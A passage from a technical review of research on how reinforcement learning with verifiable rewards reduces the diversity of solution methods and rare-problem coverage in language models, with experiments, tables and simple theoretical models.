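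The narrowing may be much milder on ordinary mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RLVR objectives, for one pass through 8,000 problems. A model sorted the correct and sound solutions by their core strategy, and people audited the sorting. Every trained model that the researchers could assess had lost some variety, but kept between 84% and 99.9% of its base model's effective number of methods.

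These percentages can be high even when a model has lost all its variety. If a base model's correct solutions amounted to only 1.2 effective methods before training, a collapse onto one would still count as 83% retained. Each objective also had only one run per model size. Still, there is no good reason to expect losses in mathematics as large as those in ModeBench's Python tasks, where a problem can have hundreds of valid answers and no particular reason to prefer one.

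### Frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models of 2026, without training them, on the first three of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Each model answered every problem eight times. The first two columns of figures below are for the hardest of the three levels and leave out Python. The last is an average over all three levels and includes some of the Python results.

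| Model | Solved within 8 tries | Distinct solutions in 8 tries | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.6% | 1.75 | 0.320 |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 1.79 | 0.302 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 1.62 | 0.264 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 1.68 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.4% | 1.54 | 0.226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.8% | 1.56 | 0.215 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.8% | 1.35 | 0.142 |

The diversity scores correspond to between 1.17 and 1.47 effective solutions per problem. On the hardest colouring problems in the test, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. If the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, that figure would have been about 19%. Even with 512 tries per problem, the model found an average of only 1.7 different colourings at that level. In Python it found 1.3 lists of divisors, out of about 355 that would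 have passed.

These results show that highly accurate models can be very repetitive, but they cannot establish that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the researchers had no checkpoints from before that stage. The repetition could equally have come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or the way each company runs its model.

Comparing the frontier models with weaker ones does not settle the question either. The most diverse model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.570 for diversity, against an average of 0.232 for the frontier models, but it solved only 27% of its problems. Some of its variety may come from lucky guesses, and a strong model may find the same easy answer each time.

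The scores also depended on the test conditions. With some guidance removed from the MathIR prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 0.87 more distinct solutions per eight correct responses at the second level. Turning off explicit reasoning raised Grok 4.3's diversity from 0.154 to 0.364 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.226 to 0.145. So at least part of the concentration depends on how people use the models.

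### Lost at the opening step

Measures based on samples cover only the solutions that a model produces. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, August 2026) avoids this limit by using Countdown problems with three or four numbers and having a solver list every valid expression. It then measures solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions that a model finds in 320 tries. Unlike pairwise diversity, solution coverage tends to rise with accuracy, so if it falls while accuracy rises, the fall must have another cause.

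They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 held-out problems:

| PPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Between steps 50 and 275, single-try accuracy rose from 0.051 to 0.285 while solution coverage fell from 0.337 to 0.111. Coverage had risen steeply before step 50, but the base model had no tuning for the task and gave a properly formatted answer on fewer than 3% of its tries, so those early steps largely taught it to format its answers. In this experiment, continued training therefore removed solutions that the partly trained model had been producing, though final coverage was still slightly above the base model's.

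Some of the fall comes from problems that the model stopped solving. It solved 91 problems at step 50 but failed on 33 of them at step 275. It gave no readable answer to any of those 33, so the cause may partly be a failure of format. The other 58 problems, which it solved at both points, are better evidence on methods. The model lost about half of its ways of solving these, with solution coverage falling from 0.564 to 0.286.

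The PPO run was unusual in using only one rollout per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. But a public series of GRPO checkpoints from another developer showed the same pattern. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 on 135 problems rose from 0.121 to 0.429, while solution coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

A method can disappear from a model's responses in two ways. The model may stop starting on it, or it may still start but no longer manage to finish. Zhou and Li separated the two by grouping solutions according to their first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for instance, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 begin with "4 ×". For any such opening b,

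chance of solving by way of b = chance of starting with b × chance of finishing correctly after b

They then gave the model the opening of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it finish. At step 275, this raised how often the model completed a valid solution of the chosen kind from 1.8% to 21.2%. Choosing a continuation at random would have succeeded about 7% of the time. In a related test, supplying only the first number, without the operation, made no difference. At step 50, the same openings had led to a valid solution only 11.3% of the time, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them.

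Another test gave a similar result. The researchers took a fixed set of correct solutions and calculated the probability of each token at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the average token up to the first operation became about 90 times less probable, compared with only about 1.3 times for the average token after it.

Some lost methods are easier to recover than others. The model used 28 openings at least 5% of the time each at step 50, but never in 320 tries at step 275. When given one of these openings, the step-275 model reached a valid solution 53% of the time, slightly more often than the step-50 model. In a separate and broader set of 276 openings that the step-275 model never used, the rate was only 9%. "Open inside" is therefore a better description of methods the model had recently been using than of those it had hardly ever used.

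Dormant methods are also hard to reach without knowing the right opening. Prompting the model to use a different method raised solution coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125. The best of 20 sampling configurations raised it to 0.194, well below the level at step 50, and reduced pass@1 to 0.238. Blending the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint worked better than prompting.

No solver can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so for these problems Zhou and Li used a rougher measure of variety, based on how much a model's first calculation differed across 64 responses. They used six standard tests to compare Qwen2.5 base models with versions that the SimpleRL project had trained by RLVR. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% after training, while pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries, barely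 moved, from 75.4% to 76.0%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, entropy fell by 41% and pass@64 stayed at 77.4%.

One school word problem illustrates the change. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, but bakes 15 too many, drops 5 and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year? One method is to work backwards from 110, adding 5, subtracting 15 and halving to get 50. Another is to let x be last year's number and solve (2x + 15) − 5 = 110. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained version never did so in 64 tries, and set up the equation in 53 of them.

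OLMo-3, a model of the same size from a different developer, shows that such narrowing is not inevitable. It went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between pairs of responses, then RLVR. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, its pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. After RLVR, it still solved the cookie problem by working backwards in 6 of 64 responses. Because OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in both its data and its training stages, this comparison can't identify what limited the narrowing. The entropy is also an imperfect measure of variety in methods, because responses that start with different calculations can still use the same method.

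### One method for everything, or one for each type of problem

Knowing what a model learned beforehand makes it easier to tell which of several methods training favours, but for most published models only the developer has this information. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained small models from scratch on data that included worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two based on computer code and one on ordinary prose. They then trained the models with PPO on the school word problems of GSM8K, using an outcome-only reward.

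A model with 150 million parameters had learned three solution formats, but before it finished its first pass through the problems, it was writing almost everything in the style of one code dataset, TinyGSM. Most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries, fell slightly towards the end of training. With a higher penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model still wrote some solutions in prose, and its single-try accuracy was about the same.

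The winner was usually the format in which the model was already most accurate, but not always. In one mixture, TinyGSM's format won although the model began by using it for only 28% of its responses and a rival code format for 62%. When the researchers doubled the amount of the rival format in pretraining, the rival won instead, despite being less accurate at the start, and the model finished with lower accuracy than in the first case. A larger model, with 1 billion parameters and all three formats, turned to prose, which had been its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM's at the outset. Convergence of this kind is evidently not a dependable search for the best method. (A format is not quite a method, either: two programs in the same style can solve a problem in different ways.)

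Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a very different result with the same kind of reward. Their problems used arithmetic that wraps round at 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model applied a list of operations to a given number. In inversion problems, it had to find the starting number from the operations and the result.

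Either type of problem can be solved forwards or backwards. The forward method applies the operations in order. This is simple for evaluation problems, where the starting number is known, but for inversion problems it means carrying an unknown x through every step. The backward method starts at the end and undoes each operation, which suits inversion problems but is awkward for evaluation problems.

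The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short problems. One saw only forward solutions, one only backward solutions, and one an equal mixture, with the method chosen at random whatever the type of problem. They then trained each version on longer problems using GRPO and an outcome-only reward. These are the single-try accuracies on the longer problems before and after that training:

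| Methods taught beforehand | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Within about 40 training steps, the version that could use both methods learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. It also learned this when 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems and only 10% were inversion problems. Accuracy was still nearly perfect, and the share of forward solutions settled at about 90%. The model kept using the backward method because it was still the better one for a tenth of the problems.

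The main difference from *Echo Chamber* is that backward attempts at long inversion problems earned much more reward than forward attempts, which nearly always failed. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same problem, so backward attempts kept that advantage however rare inversion problems were in the mix. The GSM8K problems, by contrast, were all of broadly one kind, and a format that worked for some of them would probably have worked for most. In ModeBench the methods are even more evenly matched, since every valid colouring of a graph earns the same reward, and such a reward does nothing to preserve a second method.

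The other condition is that the model must already know both methods. The forward-only version got no better at inversion problems, although the backward method would have solved nearly all of them, and the backward-only version had the same trouble with evaluation problems. With reinforcement learning, the model got better at using the methods that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had taught it and at choosing between them, but it did not discover a method it lacked. They conclude that a model should see a variety of methods before reinforcement learning begins. Their evidence comes from one small model and an artificial task, with both methods taught in equal amounts, so it shows that a model can learn to match methods to problems, but not that this is common.

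This result also makes diversity scores harder to interpret. The version of the model that had learned both methods initially used either one on any problem, but by the end of training it used one for each problem type. Its responses to the same problem became less varied, even though it kept both methods and became far more accurate. Pairwise diversity, which compares responses to the same problem, cannot distinguish this model from one that uses a single method for everything. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to compare the methods used on different problems.

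The handshake puzzle shows how the choice of training problems could affect which methods a model keeps. On the original puzzle, a model can stop adding without losing reward. If the training set also includes the version in which each newcomer greets only the last three people to arrive, adding will earn a reward on that version, while multiplying will not. This should help to keep adding in use, provided the model still tries it often enough on those problems for some rollouts to succeed.

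## Why methods that are already common get reinforced

The objective gives a model no reason to drop a correct method, so the explanation for any narrowing lies in how the algorithm turns a handful of samples into an update. (Problems on which every rollout fails are a separate matter, since they offer no correct method to reinforce.)

### What the objective leaves open

Moving probability from one correct response to another does not change how often the model is right, so it does not change the objective. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies therefore tie for the best score on any problem with at least two correct responses.

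Some papers claim more than this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that, without a term rewarding randomness, any optimal policy gives a single response a probability of 1. The proof relies on the fact that a linear function on the set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability. But when several corners tie, every mixture of them is also a maximum. Tossing a coin between multiplying and adding is therefore as optimal as always multiplying.

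### The feedback loop

Lochab and colleagues derived the drift towards common methods for a simple softmax policy, in which each solution mode i has its own adjustable score z_i:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The ratio of two modes depends only on the gap between their scores, because log(p1/p2) = z1 − z2. In an update on K rollouts, each correct rollout raises the score of its own mode by η × A, where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage that all correct rollouts share. (GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the other terms in the softmax gradient cancel.) On average, K × p_i of the rollouts use mode i. If A is treated as fixed, then

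average change in log(p1/p2) = η × K × A × (p1 − p2)

The more common method pulls ahead, and a wider gap makes it pull ahead faster.

Suppose a model has three correct methods, which it uses on 30%, 15% and 1% of its tries, and is wrong on the other 54%. In a typical group 46% of rollouts succeed, so A = (1 − 0.46)/√(0.46 × 0.54) ≈ 1.08. Setting η × K to 1 makes the step unrealistically large but keeps the arithmetic simple. The log-ratio of the first two methods grows by 1.08 × (0.30 − 0.15) ≈ 0.16, which takes their ratio from 2 to about 2.35. For the first and third methods, the growth is 1.08 × (0.30 − 0.01) ≈ 0.31, and the ratio goes from 30 to about 41. (The advantage actually varies with the luck of each group. With groups of eight, allowing for this makes the average drift about 7% smaller.)

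The rarest method becomes rarer because it seldom appears. A group of eight rollouts has a 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%, chance of containing it. When it does appear, its rollout gets the same advantage as any other correct one. In the other 92.3% of groups, nothing raises its score.

A method's share of the correct responses can fall without the method becoming less likely overall. If the wrong answers in the example are all the same, the update takes a lot of probability away from that one error, and the rarest method rises from 1% to about 1.09%, though its share of the correct responses still falls. If the wrong answers are spread over many different errors, each error is too rare for the update to suppress it much, and the rarest method drops to about 0.89%.

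The same contrast appears if the model keeps following the average update in small steps:

| | Accuracy | First method | Second method | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 46% | 30% | 15% | 1% |
| Errors all alike | 90% | 71% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Errors all alike | 99% | 90% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Errors scattered | 90% | 85% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Errors scattered | 99% | 98% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

d'Aliberti and colleagues state the limiting result for this kind of model: the correct mode that starts ahead of all the others ends up with all the probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, call the collapse inevitable and describe the ratio between outcomes as growing exponentially. With a 1-or-0 reward, however, the process slows down. The average advantage of a correct response shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, and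 a group in which every rollout succeeds causes no update at all. A real training run stops long before the limit, so how much variety it destroys depends on how long it lasts and on what kinds of error the model makes.

### What picks the winner

The formula favours whichever method is most common at the start, and a method can be common just because there are many ways to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which 35 paths led to one goal and seven to another, with the same reward at both. If every path were equally likely at first, attempts would reach the first goal five times as often as the second. Early in GRPO training, attempts reached both goals, but by the end nearly all went to the first, even with a bonus for randomness. By the same logic, a mathematical method that can be phrased in many ways could displace an equally good one that can be phrased in few.

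When methods start out equally likely, chance determines which one training favours. With two such methods and six correct rollouts in a group, the split is three and three only 31% of the time. In the other 69% of such groups, one method is reinforced more and is then more likely to appear in the next group. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation, where GRPO started with three equally likely correct outputs and settled on an arbitrary one.

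The reinforcement of common methods has been compared to a Pólya urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. If anything, this comparison understates the effect. An early lead in the urn tends to persist but not to grow, because each colour's expected share stays the same from one draw to the next, whereas the leading method's share of the correct responses is expected to grow in the softmax model.

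So far, every method has been equally reliable. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when success rates differ. In their model, a policy first picks a reasoning pattern and then succeeds or fails at a rate that depends on the pattern and does not change during training. If s1 and s2 are the success rates of two patterns and S is the model's overall accuracy, then under the average update

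change in log(p1/p2) is proportional to p1 × (s1 − S) − p2 × (s2 − S)

Training raises a pattern's score if its success rate is above the model's current average and lowers it if the rate is below. The size of the change is also proportional to how often the model uses the pattern, so a common, fairly good pattern can hold back a rare, better one.

Suppose a model uses a common method, which works 80% of the time, on 70% of its tries. It uses a poor method, which works 10% of the time, on 25% of its tries, and an excellent method, which works 90% of the time, on the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 63%. The push on the common method is 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.63) = 0.119, and the push on the excellent one is 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.63) = 0.0135, about a ninth as much, so the gap between them widens at first. Later, when the model uses the common method almost all the time, its accuracy is close to 80%,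 the push on that method fades, and only the excellent method is still well above average.

Chen, Li and Zou proved that the best pattern eventually dominates, but their bound on how long this takes can grow faster than exponentially as the pattern's starting share shrinks. The proof follows average updates, which always include some contribution from a rare pattern, whereas real training uses finite groups of samples, which can miss it. A method with a 5% share appears in about a third of groups of eight, but if its share falls to 0.1% in the meantime, it appears in fewer than 1%.

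The experiments covered sums with many terms, a simplified Countdown game, and geometry and number theory problems based on a standard mathematics collection. They compared how often each pattern appeared before and after training with PPO. On every task, the models moved towards patterns with higher success rates. In Countdown, the success rate of each pattern barely changed, so most of the improvement came from choosing better patterns. However, a language model did most of the sorting of responses into patterns, and some patterns were features such as how often a response checked its own work, which are not really separate methods.

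Earlier experiments partly fit this account. The models that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained learned to work forwards on one type of problem and backwards on the other, as selection by success rate would predict. In *Echo Chamber*, one code format prevailed over a more accurate one after the researchers doubled its share of the pretraining data, which shows that starting frequency matters. But the largest model in that study turned to prose, which was neither its most common format nor its most accurate, and a theory with fixed success rates cannot explain that. Zhou and Li also found that their model became better at finishing some solutions during training, so success rates are not always fixed.

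### What a penalty for drifting would preserve

Many developers subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The objective becomes

E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

where π0 is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives log π(y) = log π0(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Therefore

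π*(y) is proportional to π0(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Every correct response has the same reward, so the formula multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratios as they were in the base model. In the example with three methods, the first remains 2 times as likely as the second and 30 times as likely as the third. A β of about 0.42 gives 90% accuracy, with probabilities of 59%, 29% and 2% for the three methods. The feedback loop with scattered errors reached the same accuracy with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 0.2%.

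As β, the weight on the KL penalty, approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong responses removed and the rest scaled up. The exact optimum with a KL penalty therefore keeps equally rewarded solutions in the same proportions as the base model, so a method that was a thirtieth as common as another stays a thirtieth as common.

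Sinha and colleagues say that their result holds with or without a KL penalty, provided the objective is still expected reward. But adding the penalty changes the objective. Once a method becomes more common relative to another than it was in the base model, the penalty starts to counteract the increase. Collapse may still happen in practice, but the optimal policy under the penalised objective is not collapsed.

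The penalty's push can be very weak at the settings developers use. Chen, Li and Zou give 0.001 as a typical value of β. At that value, if the ratio of one method's frequency to another's grows to ten times what it was in the base model, the penalty lowers the first method's reward by only 0.001 × log 10, or about 0.0023, relative to the second's. Some developers omit the penalty.

A network may also be unable to represent the exact optimum, which can make a less varied policy the best one available. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is 93% accurate and keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. Another is 98% accurate but gives 88% of its probability to a single response. The filtered model would score better than both, but if these two are the only choices, the concentrated policy wins when the penalty weight β is below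 about 0.064, because its five extra points of accuracy then outweigh the lost variety. The example shows how a trade-off between accuracy and variety could arise, but not how often real networks face one.

Differences in success rate can matter even more. In Chen, Li and Zou's analysis, the best policy with a KL penalty multiplies each pattern's original frequency by e^(s/β), where s is the pattern's success rate. If two patterns start out equally common, and one works 90% of the time and the other 80%, then with a β of 0.02 the first ends up about 148 times as common as the second. This formula assumes that training can change only which pattern the model chooses. The result that ratios stay the same assumes that training can also remove the mistakes within each pattern. In that case, the patterns end up in proportion to how often each originally gave a correct response, which is 0.90 to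 0.80 here. How much variety a penalty preserves therefore depends on whether the model learns to carry out its weaker methods better or stops using them.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough compared with β, the optimal policy puts almost all the probability on the best one. The theorem does not apply when the strategies earn equal rewards.

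Experiments suggest that a stronger penalty helps a little. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) raised the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10 when training a model to prove theorems. The model then no longer fell behind its base model over many tries, but it did not do much better than the base model. In *Echo Chamber*, a model trained with a higher penalty still wrote some of its solutions in prose.

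### When methods share parameters

The feedback loop is simplified in that each method has its own score. In a real model, the same parameters produce every response, so an update that makes one response more likely changes the probabilities of all the others. d'Aliberti and colleagues list this effect among the things their model leaves out, along with clipping, the KL penalty and the behaviour of the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the parameters.

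Huang and colleagues measured the effect of sharing. If U_i is the gradient of the log-probability of response i, then reinforcing response j changes the log-probability of response i by approximately

η × A_j × (U_i · U_j)

The product U_i · U_j measures how strongly the two responses are linked. Reinforcing one response makes the other more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative. These products were calculated for correct responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems, after another model had sorted the responses by method. Responses that used the same method were much more positively linked than responses that used different methods, whose links were weak or negative.

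These measurements support the simple model in one respect, because two solutions that use the same method in different words do seem to become more likely together, roughly as if they shared a score. Negative links between methods would make the competition stronger than in the softmax model, because each success with the common method would directly weaken the others. However, the measurements come from one model that had not yet gone through this training, and the links could change during training.

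Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, standard RLVR algorithms put nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy early in training. Measurements on ordinary mathematics show much less concentration, and the trained models that Yu and colleagues could assess kept at least 84% of their base models' effective number of methods. The theorem defines a strategy by how responses interact during updates, so its strategies need not match the methods people would recognise. Its conditions also may not hold closely enough in practice.

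Sharing between problems can also protect a method. The softmax model treats each problem separately, but a network that learns to use a method on one problem may become more likely to use it on others. That may be why the model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained kept its backward method even when only a tenth of its training problems favoured it.

### Rare proofs in theorem proving

He and colleagues found a bias towards common solutions that the softmax model does not predict. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so a lucky guess cannot earn a reward. They used GRPO for a single pass over about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than its base model when both had up to 16 tries, but worse when both had several hundred.

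To see which proofs the training had reinforced, He and colleagues ranked the attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the base model. They then checked whether each correct proof had become more likely by the end of training. Correct proofs that were more probable at the start were more likely to have gained probability, and the least probable ones almost never did. They call this pattern rank bias.

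The feedback loop cannot fully explain the result, because all these rare proofs appeared in a group and earned a reward. In the softmax model, a correct rollout raises a method's score by the same amount whether the method is rare or common. He et al. had expected the rare proofs, if anything, to gain probability more easily. GRPO's clipping rule lets every response's probability grow by the same factor in an update, and multiplying a tiny probability by 1.2 takes very little from other responses. They concluded that the bias probably came from the optimiser rather than the objective.

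Andre He and colleagues found the same bias towards common solutions in a much smaller system, a two-layer network choosing among 128 actions. Their theorem prover improved when they took several gradient steps on each batch instead of one. They suggest that the common proofs reach the clipping limit in the first steps, so the later steps reinforce the rare ones. The improvement fits this explanation, but they did not isolate what in the optimiser causes the bias.

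Shared parameters are a plausible cause. A typical proof resembles many of the other successful proofs in training, so updates on those proofs also make it more likely. Those updates do little to make an unusual proof more likely, and they may outweigh the effect of its own single success. The links that Huang and colleagues measured are some evidence for this explanation, but they studied mathematical solutions in ordinary language, and nobody has yet tested the idea on Lean proofs. The effect may also differ in reasoning models, since nearly all the Lean responses were under 512 tokens long.

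### Habits that grow under random rewards

Training can reinforce common habits even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

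Something besides the feedback loop must have steered the updates towards this result. If rewards are random, a correct response is no more likely to earn one than a wrong response, so the average advantage is zero for every method.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how the researchers explained the effect of random rewards by the clipping rule, which limits how far an update can usefully change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, an update can usefully raise a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but a rare token's only from 0.010 to 0.012. For a token at 0.90, the upper limit would be 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never restrains an increase, but it still restrains a decrease below 0.72. Random increases and decreases would then tend to leave likely tokens even more likely. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in the style of computer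 code, and on this account random rewards strengthened that habit, which happened to help with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but disagrees about what the model was recalling. It argues that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test problems during pretraining, and that random rewards made it more likely to retrieve the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

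*Exploration vs Exploitation* questions the role of clipping, arguing that the bias is too small to guide learning and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that *Spurious Rewards* itself reported occasional high-performing runs without clipping. The choice of training problems also matters. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math improved when it was trained on mathematics, but when it was trained on general chat prompts, it hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

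The model was already likely to produce both code-style reasoning and memorised answers, so under either explanation this would be another case of training strengthening an existing tendency. The process would differ from the feedback loop, however, because it acts on individual tokens and does not depend on which answers are correct. Given the dispute over clipping, it is also unclear how much this process contributes in ordinary training, where correct rewards steer the updates much more strongly.

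## Why rare successes on hard problems disappear

The feedback loop that favours common methods requires correct rollouts. On a hard problem, all the rollouts in a training group often fail, even when the model could solve the problem given a few hundred tries. Coverage falls when training makes those rare successes rarer, and most of this decline seems to come from what the model learns on other problems.

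### A problem solved once in a hundred tries

Suppose the base model solves a boundary problem on 1% of its tries. The chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99^256, or 92.4%, so a test would usually count the problem as covered. But a training group often has only eight rollouts, and the chance that all eight fail is 0.99^8, or 92.3%. (The two figures are close only by coincidence.) What GRPO does next depends on the number of successes in the group:

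| Successes out of eight | Chance | Direct effect of a 1-or-0 reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | None, because every advantage is 0 |
| One | 7.5% | A strong push towards the success (+2.65) and a mild push away from each failure (−0.38) |
| Two to seven | 0.3% | A push towards every success, weaker for each one the more there are |
| Eight | Practically 0 | None, because every advantage is 0 |

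At this rate, the problem would come up about 13 times, on average, before a group contained a success. Each pass through the training set includes the problem once, so even after 20 passes there would be a 20% chance that the model had never solved it.

A single success can be enough for a model to learn a hard problem. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a model on one hard problem and found that the reward often stayed at zero until a lucky success, after which the model quickly learned to solve it. In an ordinary run, though, the model also trains on thousands of other problems before that success, and they influence it far more. Bay and Yearick showed that GRPO scales its first update on a group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, that factor is about 0.46 for a problem with a 50% success rate and 0.026 for one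 with a 1% success rate, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

Groups without successes are common. Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 tries on more than half the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used training set. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try would fail all 32 tries 72% of the time, so the unsolved problems must be a mixture of boundary problems and problems the model cannot solve at all.

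A group of wrong responses gives no training signal only if they all earn the same reward. In the GRPO runs in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), a wrong answer scored −0.5 if it was in the required format and −1 if it was not. If all eight responses in a group are wrong but seven use the format, those seven get a small positive advantage, and the update makes them slightly more likely.

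### The two-mode model

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a July 2026 study by Todd Zhou, uses these group outcomes to build a simple model of how coverage disappears. It splits the base model's responses to a problem into a correct family, with total probability w, and an incorrect family, with probability 1 − w. The exact optimum under a KL penalty would make every correct response more likely. With a penalty weight β of 0.42, for instance, w would rise from 1% to about 10%. The penalised objective therefore favours rare successes, and Zhou attributes their loss to the small number of rollouts.

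The model then supposes that training ends in one of two ways. If w is at least some threshold τ, the policy commits entirely to the correct family. If w is below τ, it commits to the incorrect one. The change in pass@k is then

+(1 − w)^k if w ≥ τ

−[1 − (1 − w)^k] if w < τ

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training moves success rates above a threshold between them to 100% and those below it to 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 50%, while the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. On the harder problem alone, pass@1 falls by one point and pass@256 by 92 points.

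The threshold is an assumption. GRPO's formula does not produce such a cut-off, and Todd Zhou states that the result does not depend on GRPO behaving this way. The model shows how commitment would affect pass@k, and the rollout arithmetic explains why rare successes get so little reinforcement, but neither explains what pushes the policy towards the incorrect family.

To look for the predicted pattern, Todd Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and tested it on 3,000 held-out problems, sorted by how often the base model solved them. One set of base-model responses determined the sorting and a separate set measured the change, so lucky sorting cannot explain the losses. These are the averages over the three runs:

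| Group of problems | Base model's success rate per try | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solved easily | Above 60% | No separate figures |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | No separate figures |
| Boundary | About 0.2% to 10% | pass@256 down 39 points; 654 problems lost; 19% of the base model's entropy left; 0.4 distinct correct responses per problem |
| Out of reach | Below about 0.2% | 0.1 distinct correct responses per problem |
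| All 3,000 | | pass@1 of 25.0%; pass@256 of 68.3%; 201 problems lost |

The last two counts of lost problems cannot both be right, because the total for all 3,000 should include the 654 boundary problems. The study also does not give the number of problems in each group.

The diagnostic also needs independent replication before it can be treated as strong evidence, because three results from its main tests are identical to figures that Yue and colleagues had published for step 150 of their own run. After 1,000 updates, GRPO averaged 25.1% for pass@1 and 68.3% for pass@256 on held-out competition problems, and 97.2% for pass@256 on MATH-500. Separate experiments of such different lengths would rarely agree so exactly.

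### How updates on other problems do the damage

The 3,000 problems were not in the training set, so the model never drew a training group for any of them. The same is true of the test problems on which other researchers have measured falling coverage. Empty groups on these problems therefore cannot explain why their rare solutions became less likely. Updates on other problems caused the decline by changing the parameters that all problems share. Empty groups in training contribute indirectly, by removing updates that might have made those solutions more likely.

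Nguyen, La and colleagues give a formula for this influence. When the model updates on response y to problem x, the log-probability of response y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

η × K × A(x, y), where K = ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)

Here η is the learning rate and A is the advantage, as before. K is the product of the gradients for two responses. Huang and colleagues measured this product between solutions to the same problem, but here the two responses are to different problems.

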